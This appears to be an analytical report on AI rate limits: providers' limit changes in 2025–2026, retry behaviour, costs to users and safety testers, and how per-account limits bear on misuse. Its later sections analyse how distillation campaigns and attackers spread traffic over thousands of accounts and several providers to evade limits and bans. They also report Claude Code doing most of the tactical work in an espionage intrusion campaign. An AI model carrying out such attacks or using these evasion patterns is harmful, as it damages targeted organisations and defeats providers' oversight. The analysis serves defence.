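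The increase also applied only to Claude Code, not to Anthropic's other apps. In the same week, Anthropic again let subscribers use outside agent tools such as OpenClaw on their plans, but counted that usage against a separate monthly credit, Axios reported in *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Agents can use far more tokens than a person typing, so limiting outside tools separately could make it safer for Anthropic to offer a larger allowance in its own tool.

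Competition is a stronger explanation for the extension on 12 July. Anthropic extended the higher weekly limits and subscribers' access to Fable 5 by a week, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar ability. Willison (2026) attributed the extension to that release. He also recalled that Anthropic had originally made Fable 5's place in the plans temporary because it wanted a better idea of demand and available computing before committing itself. Six days later, Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave a new end date a month away, which suggests either that the company had learned it could sustain the extra usage or that ending the promotion had become too damaging.

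Anthropic said it chose the September level after evaluating how much Claude Code usage it could sustainably provide, according to Saini (2026) in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*. paddo argues that the limit is really the price, because subscribers pay a flat fee and Anthropic can make the plan cheaper or more expensive by changing how much usage it includes. On this view, the September change raised the price per unit of usage by 20% for subscribers who use their whole allowance, since the same fee now bought 125 units instead of 150.

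The two explanations are compatible, because a subscriber's fee mainly has to cover machine time. They would lead to different predictions if capacity became plentiful. If price is the main consideration, Anthropic might keep the weekly limits unchanged even when machines are idle. The company's next change fits either explanation. In October it removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its most expensive plan but left every weekly allowance unchanged, as EconoTimes reported in *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

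### Google's cuts to free access

In early December 2025, Google cut the free API limit for its Gemini Flash model from 250 requests a day to 20. Developers discovered the change when their programs stopped working. In *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Google representative replied that the company had reduced free access to some models to shift computing capacity to Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro, its new text and image models. In another thread, *Gemini - rate limit 20 RPD*, a similar reply said Google "had to shuffle compute there".

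Demand is the most likely cause. The cut came within weeks of a popular launch and followed other cuts in Google's app. Google had stopped promising free users five Gemini 3 Pro prompts a day and reduced their daily Nano Banana Pro images from three to two, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 3 Pro is so good* (2025). On 28 November, OpenAI also cut free users of its video app, Sora, from 30 videos a day to six, and left paying subscribers' limits unchanged. The head of Sora wrote that "our gpus are melting", as Tom's Guide reported in *Google and OpenAI are cutting back free usage for Gemini 3 Pro*.

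Many developers on the forum thought Google wanted to push them into paying. One objected that people who moved to the paid API would keep using the same machines, so the cut would free little capacity. That holds only if most free users paid to continue, and some wrote that they had switched to other companies instead. Google may also have had both motives, since a provider short of machines has good reason to give them to paying customers. Another developer complained that the paid API kept returning 429 errors too. This is only one report, but a real shortage would cause such errors and a sales tactic alone would not.

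A Google representative called the free tier "best effort" and "highly unstable", and said that the company tried to give notice but often had to act quickly. A provider that needs machines within days can take them fastest from free users, because it has no contract with them and loses no revenue. Free limits are therefore probably a more sensitive sign of scarcity than paid limits.

### OpenAI's resets in July 2026

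A launch doesn't always lead to cuts. Around the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI repeatedly reset Codex subscribers' weekly usage to zero before the week was over. minimaxir (2026), a subscriber who blogged about the resets, lists six in nine days: one on 9 July, two on 10 July, and one each on 14, 15 and 17 July. OpenAI also gave some subscribers free "banked" resets, which they could save and use later.

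On 12 July, OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour limit for its Plus, Business and Pro plans as well. PC Watch reports that OpenAI announced this alongside changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, and that it reset usage to mark 6 million active users. Some subscribers' banked resets failed. OpenAI couldn't easily tell whose, so it gave another reset to everyone who had tried to use one in the two hours after it extended the feature to the web and mobile apps.

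A reset only returns what someone has already used, so six resets cost OpenAI much less than six extra weeks of usage for every subscriber. Over nine days, a person who steadily uses one allowance a week would use about 1.3 allowances with or without the resets. Someone who could use up the allowance before each reset and again after the last one could in theory use seven. minimaxir, who tried hard to use the full allowance, still had at least half of it left at almost every reset. On a $100 monthly plan, a full week is worth about $25, so each of those resets returned about $12 or less.

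Efficiency gains might have offset part of the extra usage the resets provided. Android Authority reports that improvements to GPT-5.6 gave users 10% more usage, far less than the heaviest subscribers could have gained from the resets. minimaxir suggests a more cynical explanation, that resets keep heavy users who might otherwise try a rival's product while waiting for their allowance to renew. Several new rivals were available that July, including Anthropic's Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3.

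The cynical explanation fits the timing well. OpenAI loosened its limits when a popular new model brought in more traffic. If scarcity alone had set the limits, OpenAI should have tightened them, as it had with Sora and as Google had with Gemini. Anthropic extended its own promotion on the same day that OpenAI removed its five-hour limit. But a company can loosen limits to compete only if it has computing capacity to spare, so the resets are also indirect evidence that OpenAI had more spare capacity in July 2026 than in November 2025.

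OpenAI treated its API customers differently. In May it had begun selling them guaranteed capacity on contracts of one to three years, and within two months it was giving subscribers extra usage for free. This makes commercial sense if subscribers can switch coding tools much more easily than companies can replace an API they have built a product on.

### How companies announce changes

The public record contains more about increases than cuts, because companies have reason to publicise an increase. Anthropic announced the May limits at a conference and published a table of them, while Google explained its December cut in replies to angry developers. Release notes can also omit a large change. Anthropic's notes for 6 May list five updates to its tools for building agents but not the Opus increase, which for some customers was the largest in the company's published limits. minimaxir notes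 that the public often learned of OpenAI's resets only from an executive's personal account.

The same action can also have different causes. In June 2026 Anthropic reset the five-hour and weekly limits of all its subscribers, which looked like OpenAI's resets a few weeks later. According to Claude Marketplaces (2026), Anthropic did this because a bug had shown about 3% of Claude Code's Pro and Max users the wrong weekly limit and blocked some of their messages. Without that explanation, an observer could easily have mistaken the reset for a response to a competitor.

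Even the size of a change to subscription limits is uncertain, because Anthropic publishes percentages but not the number of tokens in a weekly allowance. If a new model used 25% more of the allowance for the same work, a subscriber with the September limit would get no more done than under the old standard limit.

Hourly figures for utilisation, the share of a provider's machines in use, would settle most of these questions, but no provider discussed here publishes them regularly. Everything Anthropic announced in spring 2026, for example, is consistent with two explanations of why it raised its limits in June. If its machines were, say, 95% busy in April and 70% busy in June, the new chips clearly relieved a shortage, and the increase was an easy decision. If they were 95% busy in both months, Anthropic raised its limits while still short of machines, and competition for customers is a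 much better explanation.

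## What users do when limits tighten or loosen

Providers rarely publish how often they refuse requests, but Datadog, which monitors its customers' software, can count the failures. It reported in 2026 that about 5% of requests to AI models failed in production, and that capacity limits caused nearly 60% of those failures. Capacity limits therefore stopped roughly 3% of all requests. The data came from thousands of organisations, but companies that pay for monitoring are probably larger and busier than the average API customer. "Capacity limits" could also include both requests that exceeded a customer's own cap and requests that failed because the provider's machines were full.

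*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models, from April to June 2025. Only five, about 3%, involved 429 errors, while 115 involved code 500, a general server failure. This doesn't contradict Datadog's figure, because a server is working as intended when it refuses a customer who has reached a cap, so nobody opens a high-severity incident.

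For *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (2026), Gergely Orosz surveyed more than 900 readers of his newsletter for software engineers. About 30% regularly reached token or usage limits, according to Halfbuilt, a blog that summarised the results. People who answer a survey about AI tools probably use them more than most engineers do.

Forum posts are even more skewed, because people who never reach a limit have nothing to report. Of 30 threads about limits and billing on OpenAI's community forum, the most viewed had 11,772 views. It dates from December 2023 and is about a cap of 100 requests on a new model. None of the ten threads from 2025 and 2026 had more than 600 views. Older threads have had longer to collect views, so the difference may not mean that higher limits bother fewer people.

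Press reports of cancellations are also hard to interpret because users may leave for reasons other than limits. In spring 2026 some Claude Code users complained of stricter limits, and some said on social media that they were cancelling. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that those who cancelled blamed poor performance, and that Anthropic later found three bugs that had affected the tool since 4 March. These posts don't show how many people left because of the limits.

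### What one refusal does to a long task

A person chatting with a model can wait a minute after a rejected request and ask again. A rejection can disrupt an agent's work more, because each of its calls depends on the ones before.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to change how a program stores dates, and the job needs 40 calls. Each call resends the whole conversation, which grows by 500 tokens at every step. After 24 calls the agent has edited 15 of the 25 files that need changing, and the 25th call gets a 429 error.

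If the agent's software waits and resends the call, the programmer loses perhaps a minute. If the software treats the error as final, the agent stops with 15 files using the new date format and 10 using the old one, and the program may no longer run. By then the agent has sent 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = 150,000 input tokens, and the programmer has to pay for much of that work again or work out by hand where the agent stopped.

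Tasks that need many calls are likely to hit a rate limit. If 3% of calls fail because of limits and the failures are independent, a 40-call task has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.97⁴⁰) of at least one failure. In practice, these failures come in clusters, so fewer tasks hit one, but those that do may hit several in a row.

In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report starting 11 Claude Code agents at once on a single Anthropic API key. Three failed after using about 45,000 tokens each, two from dropped connections and one from a 502 error, which usually means that a server in between got a bad response. All 11 agents also shared one network proxy, so Anthropic's rate limit may not have been the cause. They believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

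### Why immediate retries multiply the load

The obvious response to a refused request is to resend it immediately. When many programs do this at the same time, they can produce far more traffic than the work requires.

Suppose 40 programs share a limit of 60 requests per minute, which the provider enforces as one request per second. All 40 send a request at the same moment, so one passes and 39 fail. The table compares three ways of retrying over the next minute or so, assuming refused requests don't count toward the limit.

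| When the refused programs retry | Requests sent | Requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth of a second | 7,840 | 40 |
| After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, all together | 259 | 7 |
| Once, at a random moment within the next minute | 79 | About 25 |

The first method suits the customer because it finishes the work in 39 seconds, but it harms everyone else by sending 196 requests for each one that passes. If refused requests also count toward the limit, as they do at OpenAI, it fails completely because the programs use up the allowance faster than it refills.

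The second method, exponential backoff, has each program double its wait after every failure. This cuts the traffic, but the programs keep returning at the same moment, and only one can get through each time. Agyemang and colleagues point out that separate agents also return in this way when a limit stops them at the same time.

The remedy is to add a random delay, often called jitter, and to keep lengthening the waits. With the third method, about 15 programs would still be waiting after a minute. If each retried at a random moment over the next two minutes, about 13 would get through.

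OpenAI tells customers to treat the waiting time in a "Retry-After" header as a minimum, add a random delay to it, and limit both the number of attempts and the total time. Its own programming libraries already retry after some errors, so developers who add their own retries can send more requests than they expect. If a library makes up to three attempts per call and the developer's program calls it up to six times, one piece of work can produce 18 requests.

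Agyemang and colleagues tested retries on a simulated API that also produced random errors. When their software coordinated retries for 11 agents, all of them finished. With retries switched off, seven failed. Nine failed when the software did nothing except limit how many requests the agents could have in progress. But in another run of the same scenario, two agents failed even with everything switched on. The simulated agents also stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the test exaggerates the benefit for programs that already retry.

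Retries can't help for long when a limit is too low for the work. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), models negotiated with each other over 950 games, and each call could be retried up to ten times, with waits rising from 2 seconds to a maximum of 120. If the waits doubled each time, they would add up to about ten minutes. The three main models always recovered. A fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, failed to produce a decision 20 times because of sustained rate limiting, and the researchers left those rounds out of their analysis.

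### How users adapt and what it costs them

Customers who keep reaching a limit can change what they send, when they send it or whom they send it to.

Caching is often the easiest change, since Anthropic doesn't count text read from the cache toward its input limit. The developer has to put the fixed text first and keep it identical. Writing text to the cache also uses tokens. Under Anthropic's older capacity commitments, a customer who caches a document for a short time and reads it once uses 1.35 times its length in tokens, compared with 2 times for sending it twice without a cache. If the customer never reads the cached copy, they use 1.25 times the document's length instead of 1.

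Half-price batch queues work well for a million independent emails but not for an agent, whose calls depend on earlier results. If each of the 40 calls in the date-format job waited 24 hours, the job would take 40 days. A customer who reaches the request limit before the token limit can instead put several tasks into one request, as OpenAI suggests. This doesn't reduce the number of tokens much, and a failed request delays every task in it.

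Smaller models often have higher limits, as OpenAI's Luna does, but switching to one saves allowance only if it gets the job right often enough. If it uses a third as much allowance per attempt but needs four attempts where the larger model needs one, the customer uses more allowance than before. Inexperience can have a similar effect. According to Halfbuilt, the people in Orosz's survey who reached limits most often were either careful engineers doing large jobs, such as reorganising a codebase, or less experienced ones who used up tokens on repeated attempts.

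Subscribers can also plan their day around resets. Anthropic's five-hour period starts with the first message, so someone who sends a short message at 7 a.m., before starting work, gets a fresh allowance at noon instead of mid-afternoon. This costs no money, but it doesn't raise the weekly limit, and people have to fit their working hours to the resets.

Reserved capacity costs the most per minute of use for customers with uneven traffic. A reservation at $2 a minute costs $86,400 over 30 days. A company that uses it only ten hours a day still pays for all 24, so each minute of use costs 2.4 times the listed price.

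Many customers already have accounts with several providers. Datadog found that 69% of companies used three or more models, although they may have done so for price or quality rather than because of rate limits. Without giving figures, paddo says that many professional programmers now have three or four AI subscriptions and move between them.

Spreading work across hosting companies can change the results as well as the price. The research group Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that some hosts cut answers off early or allowed shorter answers than they advertised, and that problems were worse with newer models. A developer who switches hosts when one refuses a request therefore has to test each of them. The second host also won't have the first one's cached text, so it has to process the whole conversation again.

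### Who bears tight limits most

Customers with the fewest alternatives get the lowest limits. A large company can negotiate private terms, buy reserved capacity or assign an engineer to build a queue. A new organisation in Anthropic's Evaluation tier has no usage history to support a request for higher limits. Individual developers on free plans can lose access without notice, as users of Google's free API did in December 2025.

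What users do when they reach a limit also depends on who pays. The PM Archive (2026), another summary of Orosz's survey, notes that employers pay for most engineers' AI tools. An engineer whose employer pays can ask for a bigger budget, while a student or hobbyist has to wait or pay.

Academic researchers often need to test the product that the public uses, which can be hard to do at scale. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether health chatbots answer people differently depending on their location, beliefs and social circumstances. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing through the chatbots' websites. An API would have made the tests easier to run, but it may lack the memory and personalisation that the researchers wanted to study. They don't separate the effect of rate limits from that of the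 other restrictions, so their experience doesn't show that higher limits alone would solve the problem. They ask for researcher access programmes that allow large-scale testing but keep rate limits and audit logs.

Refusals can also corrupt a result without stopping the test. In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. Rate-limit errors substantially lowered some hosts' scores. If a model would get 80% of questions right but the host still refuses one question in ten, its score falls to 72%. Epoch AI used this rule only for that comparison, and it normally fixes such errors before publishing its own benchmark results. A less careful tester could publish the 72% as a measure of the model's ability.

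### Safety testers and the number of trials

Safety testers run into limits sooner than most researchers because they look for rare behaviour. Suppose a tester wants to know how often an agent sabotages a task, and the true rate is around 5%. To estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 trials.

Agyemang and colleagues put a single coding-agent session at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens. At 500,000 tokens each, 1,825 trials would use about 910 million. If all of these were new input, the test would take about three weeks at 30,000 tokens a minute, the lowest limit that Anthropic published for its Opus 4 models in October 2025. It would take less than eight hours at today's lowest published limit for Opus 5.5.

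The spend cap would now stop the tester first. At Opus 4.7's price of $5 per million input tokens, the test would cost about $4,600, more than nine times the Start tier's monthly cap. The higher rate limits therefore help an independent tester much less than the size of the increase suggests, unless someone also raises the cap and pays the bill.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that rate limits on the public product may prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists "crushingly low rate limits" among testers' practical obstacles, along with faulty APIs and models that change partway through a test. Neither work measures how many tests failed because of rate limits.

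Short deadlines make the problem worse, because a tester with half the time needs twice the throughput to run the same tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

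Some testers have special arrangements with AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given the nonprofit evaluator METR access to models and free tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This saves METR money but makes it dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits companies that sign it to giving testing teams enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It lists adjusting rate limits as one way to bring out a model's full abilities, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The same terms apply to outside evaluators, but a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code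 does not entitle academics who test a model without the company's involvement to a higher limit.

### What looser limits cost

In March 2026 an attacker stole one of METR's API keys from a researcher's app whose login check had silently failed. Over three weeks the attacker used free credits worth about $600,000, METR (2026) reported. At that average rate of about $20 a minute, the attacker would have reached the Start tier's $500 cap in 25 minutes.

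METR had grown used to large token volumes and to rate-limit errors that didn't reflect real usage, so unusual traffic didn't stand out. Not all users could see rate-limited requests on its usage dashboard. METR also received no bill for the tokens and couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spend alerts to its keys where possible.

Higher limits can also make an honest mistake more expensive. A program stuck in a loop for eight hours would have cost about $170 at the lowest Opus 4.7 limits before May 2026, and about $2,200 at the limits that replaced them. A customer with $100 of prepaid credit would lose only $100 either way. The increase is therefore riskiest for customers with large balances or monthly invoices, who need to set their own spend limits.

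People can also overspend without a software error. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, gathered details from 15 technology companies and found that spending on agents had risen so fast in two or three months that it exceeded budgets. He adds that some developers ran agents just to climb their employers' internal rankings of token use. Anthropic's increases in May didn't start this trend, because Orosz published in April. His findings show that the earlier limits were already too loose to serve as budgets for such companies.

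Users also come to depend on an allowance that the provider can withdraw. paddo argues that by September 2026, four months of extensions had led Claude Code users to see the temporary weekly limit as normal, so they experienced its partial end as a cut. He cites a commenter who pays $800 a month for several subscriptions and estimates that the same tokens would cost about $12,000 through the API. This is one user's estimate, and paddo allows that the API price may be closer to 8 times the subscription price than 15. Even at 8 times, someone who built a business on those subscriptions would pay $6,400 a month if the provider moved that usage to the API.

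## What reports of large-scale misuse show about per-account limits

A rate limit can reduce misuse in the time between an abuser's first request and the provider's ban. If an account sends requests at a rate r and the provider bans it after a time T, the account obtains at most

V = rT

answers. An account limited to 50 requests per minute (RPM) that lasts one day gets no more than 72,000. If the provider doubles the limit, the ceiling rises to 144,000, unless the provider also halves T and bans the account within 12 hours. The formula works equally well for tokens.

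An abuser with N accounts can collect N times as many answers as with one. If each account can collect answers at a rate r and lasts for a time T before it is banned, the abuser needs at least V ÷ (rT) accounts to collect V answers. A lower limit or a faster ban therefore forces them to use more accounts.

T can depend on r, because a busier account gives the provider more to notice. Suppose the provider's software raises an alarm after K requests, and staff then take time d to ban the account. The alarm comes after time K/r, so T = K/r + d, and the account obtains K + rd answers. With K = 1,000, the totals are as follows.

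| Limit | Ban comes a day after the alarm | Ban comes 10 minutes after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 RPM | 73,000 answers | 1,500 answers |
| 100 RPM | 145,000 answers | 2,000 answers |

Doubling the limit nearly doubles what an abuser gets from the slow provider, but increases what they get from the fast one by only a third.

### The distillation campaigns against Claude

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, but Anthropic and Google forbid others to distil theirs without permission. Distillation takes a great many outputs, so a limit on volume should hinder it more than other kinds of misuse.

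Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. If an exchange is one request and its answer, the average account made about 670 requests, which would take about 13 minutes at a limit of 50 requests per minute (RPM).

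Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 supports the figure of 50 RPM, which was the limit for every Claude model in the lowest numbered tier. But that tier also allowed only 8,000 output tokens a minute, so an account could send 50 requests a minute only if the answers averaged 160 tokens or less. The campaigns sought reasoning and computer code, which usually need longer answers. At 2,000 tokens per answer, an account could get four answers a minute and would need nearly three hours to get 670.

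Three hours at full speed is still very little, and there are two possible explanations. Anthropic may have banned accounts so quickly that most had only a few hours at that speed, in which case the limit and the bans worked well together and forced the companies to use thousands of accounts. Or the accounts may have lasted for weeks while sending far fewer requests than the limit allowed, in which case the limit did almost nothing.

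Anthropic did not publish how long the accounts lasted, but it found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, which favours the second explanation. A network that lost each account within hours would have had great difficulty keeping so many open. These accounts also carried unrelated customers' requests, so the average of 670 understates how busy they were.

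The number of requests per account also varied widely around the average. Anthropic said that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. Even if there were 999, they averaged about 3,400 requests each, five times the overall figure. The differences within a campaign could be even greater. If 240 of the 24,000 accounts had made 40,000 requests each, the rest would have averaged only about 270. The limit would have greatly constrained those 240 accounts, since 40,000 answers at four a minute take a week.

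### Larger campaigns later in 2026

A later accusation included dates, which allow a better test of per-account limits. According to Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June 2026 that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

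That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 444 a minute, across all the accounts. Nine accounts running without a break at 50 RPM could have handled it. If each answer was 2,000 tokens, the old output limit of 8,000 tokens a minute would have raised that to 111 accounts. The operators had 25,000, more than 200 times as many, so the rate limit cannot be the main reason they used that number.

The average account made about 1,150 requests, which is less than one a minute even if each account lasted only a day. Other factors explain the number of accounts better than rate limits do. Anthropic said in February that such networks replace banned accounts with new ones and spread traffic so that no single ban stops them. Monthly spend caps and the resellers' other customers may also have contributed.

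In September, Anthropic reported much higher figures. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to a news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. That period overlaps with the earlier campaign by about five weeks.

| Accused company and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
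|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest days between May and July 2026 | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 a day |

Traffic per account was thus about 33 times as high on the busiest days as in the spring campaign. Anthropic had raised its API limits in May and again in June, but accounts could have reached this rate without the increases. An account that makes 860 requests a day sends one about every 100 seconds, and the output limit of October 2025 would have allowed that as long as answers averaged less than about 13,400 tokens. The higher limits may have helped with longer answers or bursts, but daily averages can't show whether they did.

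Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude and used the answers as training data. Such traffic follows the daily pattern of ordinary use, so a limit high enough for an honest chatbot company would also allow it.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and used the findings in its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It attributed each of the three February campaigns "with high confidence", citing network addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records.

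Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in June. In April, the White House had accused actors, mostly based in China, of using proxy accounts for "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

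Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only in summary. Google did not report how many accounts sent the prompts or how long the campaign lasted. At 50 requests per minute, one account could send 100,000 prompts in about 33 hours.

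Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Many requests evidently still went through, but they gave the attacker less of what it wanted. r matters least in this case, because a control that acts on each answer can work before any account is banned.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI extended the accusations to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

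According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and resellers, so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. This weakens per-account limits, and the formula for one provider doesn't account for it. If an abuser can use four competing models and each provider sets the same limit, they can collect four times as much as they could from one. A provider that halves its limit may mainly send the traffic to a rival, just as customers with several AI subscriptions switch to another service when limits are tight.

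The agencies recommend that providers monitor how much a subscriber uses compared with what the subscription costs, "immediate maximum usage from new accounts", and throughput on the scale of a large company. They also want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. They recommend rate limiting as well, along with access controls and other measures, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

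The advisory is better evidence about methods than about who trained which model on what. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of models that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the advisory's dates or its list must be wrong. SecureWorld also points out that the agencies infer that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns and present no direct evidence that it directed them.

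### The limit as a reference point

"Immediate maximum usage" is meaningful only because accounts have a usage limit. Most honest customers start small. A developer tests a few requests and builds a product, then traffic grows as people start using it. An account that reaches its limit on the first day and stays there is unusual, and the provider can notice this without reading its requests.

Reaching the limit on the first day is a more useful sign of abuse when fewer honest customers do it. Suppose 100,000 new accounts include 100 abusive ones, and 60 of those reach their limit on the first day. If 1% of the honest accounts do the same, a provider that flags every such account will flag 999 honest ones, and only about 6% of the flagged accounts will be abusive. If the limit is so low that 20% of the honest accounts reach it, the provider will flag nearly 20,000 of them, and the abusive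 share will fall to 0.3%.

Signs are much stronger in combination. If half of the abusive accounts but only 1% of the honest ones also show a second sign, such as a payment method shared with many other accounts, then about 30 abusive and 10 honest accounts show both, assuming the two signs are independent. Anthropic reported a combination of identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts in DeepSeek's traffic.

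A limit can therefore be too low to work well as a reference point. Many honest newcomers must have reached the very low limits of October 2025, but far fewer will reach today's higher ones. An account that reaches today's limits stands out more, but it also collects more before anyone acts.

Some honest users may also use a new account's full limit at once. The safety tester who needs 1,825 trials within a week would do this, and a company moving an established product from another provider might too. SecureWorld makes a similar point about large business customers and people running benchmarks, and expects both false positives and false negatives.

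Anthropic's figures suggest that checking for maximum usage on the first day would have missed most of the accounts in the spring campaign, which averaged 26 requests a day each. This check may work better for subscriptions. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A subscription shared by several people could run near its allowance in every five-hour window, while most individual subscribers would not.

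### Automated cyberattacks

A break-in may need only thousands of answers from a model, far fewer than the millions needed for distillation. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and it believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

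Anthropic reported that at its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. Two requests per second is 120 per minute, more than double the 50 per minute allowed on the lowest API tier at the time, so a single account on that tier could not have kept up that pace. But the group used more than one account, and Anthropic did not say whether it ran Claude Code through the API or through subscriptions.

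A tighter limit would have slowed the attack. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. If a limit had doubled Claude's time, the target would have had one to four more hours to notice the intruder. That would have helped, but only modestly compared with the ten days Anthropic took to investigate the campaign. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during those ten days, so T differed from account to account.

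Anthropic treats the request rate as proof that software, not people, carried out the attack. The rate is evidence of the attackers' methods, but it would not distinguish them from other customers today. An honest team running a dozen coding agents could easily exceed two requests a second, and Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, 4,000 RPM, is 33 times that rate. Each of the attackers' tasks also looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says detection was eventually triggered by sustained activity, which corresponds to the K requests in the longer version of the formula.

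Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains one of the few published values of T. Criminals who had broken into a series of companies stole several AI API keys and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief who took METR's key also had access for about three weeks.

A thief who used a stolen API key constantly for three weeks could generate at most 242 million output tokens at the old limit of 8,000 a minute. At 400,000 a minute, the lowest current limit for Opus 5.5, the thief could generate 12.1 billion. Someone would have to notice the theft within about ten hours to hold the thief to the old total. A small customer's monthly spend cap would stop the thief much sooner, but a stolen key carries its owner's limits and caps, and a large company's can be very high.

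Even ten hours can be too long. In the same report, one intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In cases like these, the harm is complete before any plausible volume limit has much effect.

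Some misuse needs very few requests. Google found malware, which it calls HONESTCUE, that sends a fixed prompt to the Gemini API and uses the code it gets back to download and run a second piece of malware. Google suspects a single developer or a small group with modest skills, but a limit on volume still misses them because each copy of the program needs so little from the model.

### Whom the limits hold back

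The argument that per-account limits are weak relies on examples of organised groups with money. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially. Its customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Prices can be 70 to 90% below the official ones, although some sellers achieve this by secretly substituting cheaper models. Resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers, so some of the data used for distillation comes from ordinary use.

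Uren concludes that the market would adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban, because there is so much money in it. This is a forecast, but MiniMax's behaviour supports it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An organisation that can adapt that quickly can probably cope with a change in a rate limit.

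The official price would not deter such a company either. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, each would cost 5.5 cents at Opus 4.7's prices. The whole collection would cost about $880,000, which a company training a leading model can afford.

The counterargument is that limits make such campaigns larger, more expensive and easier to detect. The table shows the minimum number of accounts needed to collect 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each if the output limit were the only restriction.

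| How long each account lasts | At 8,000 output tokens per minute | At 400,000 output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 67,000 | About 1,300 |
| 1 day | About 2,800 | 56 |
| 10 days | 278 | 6 |
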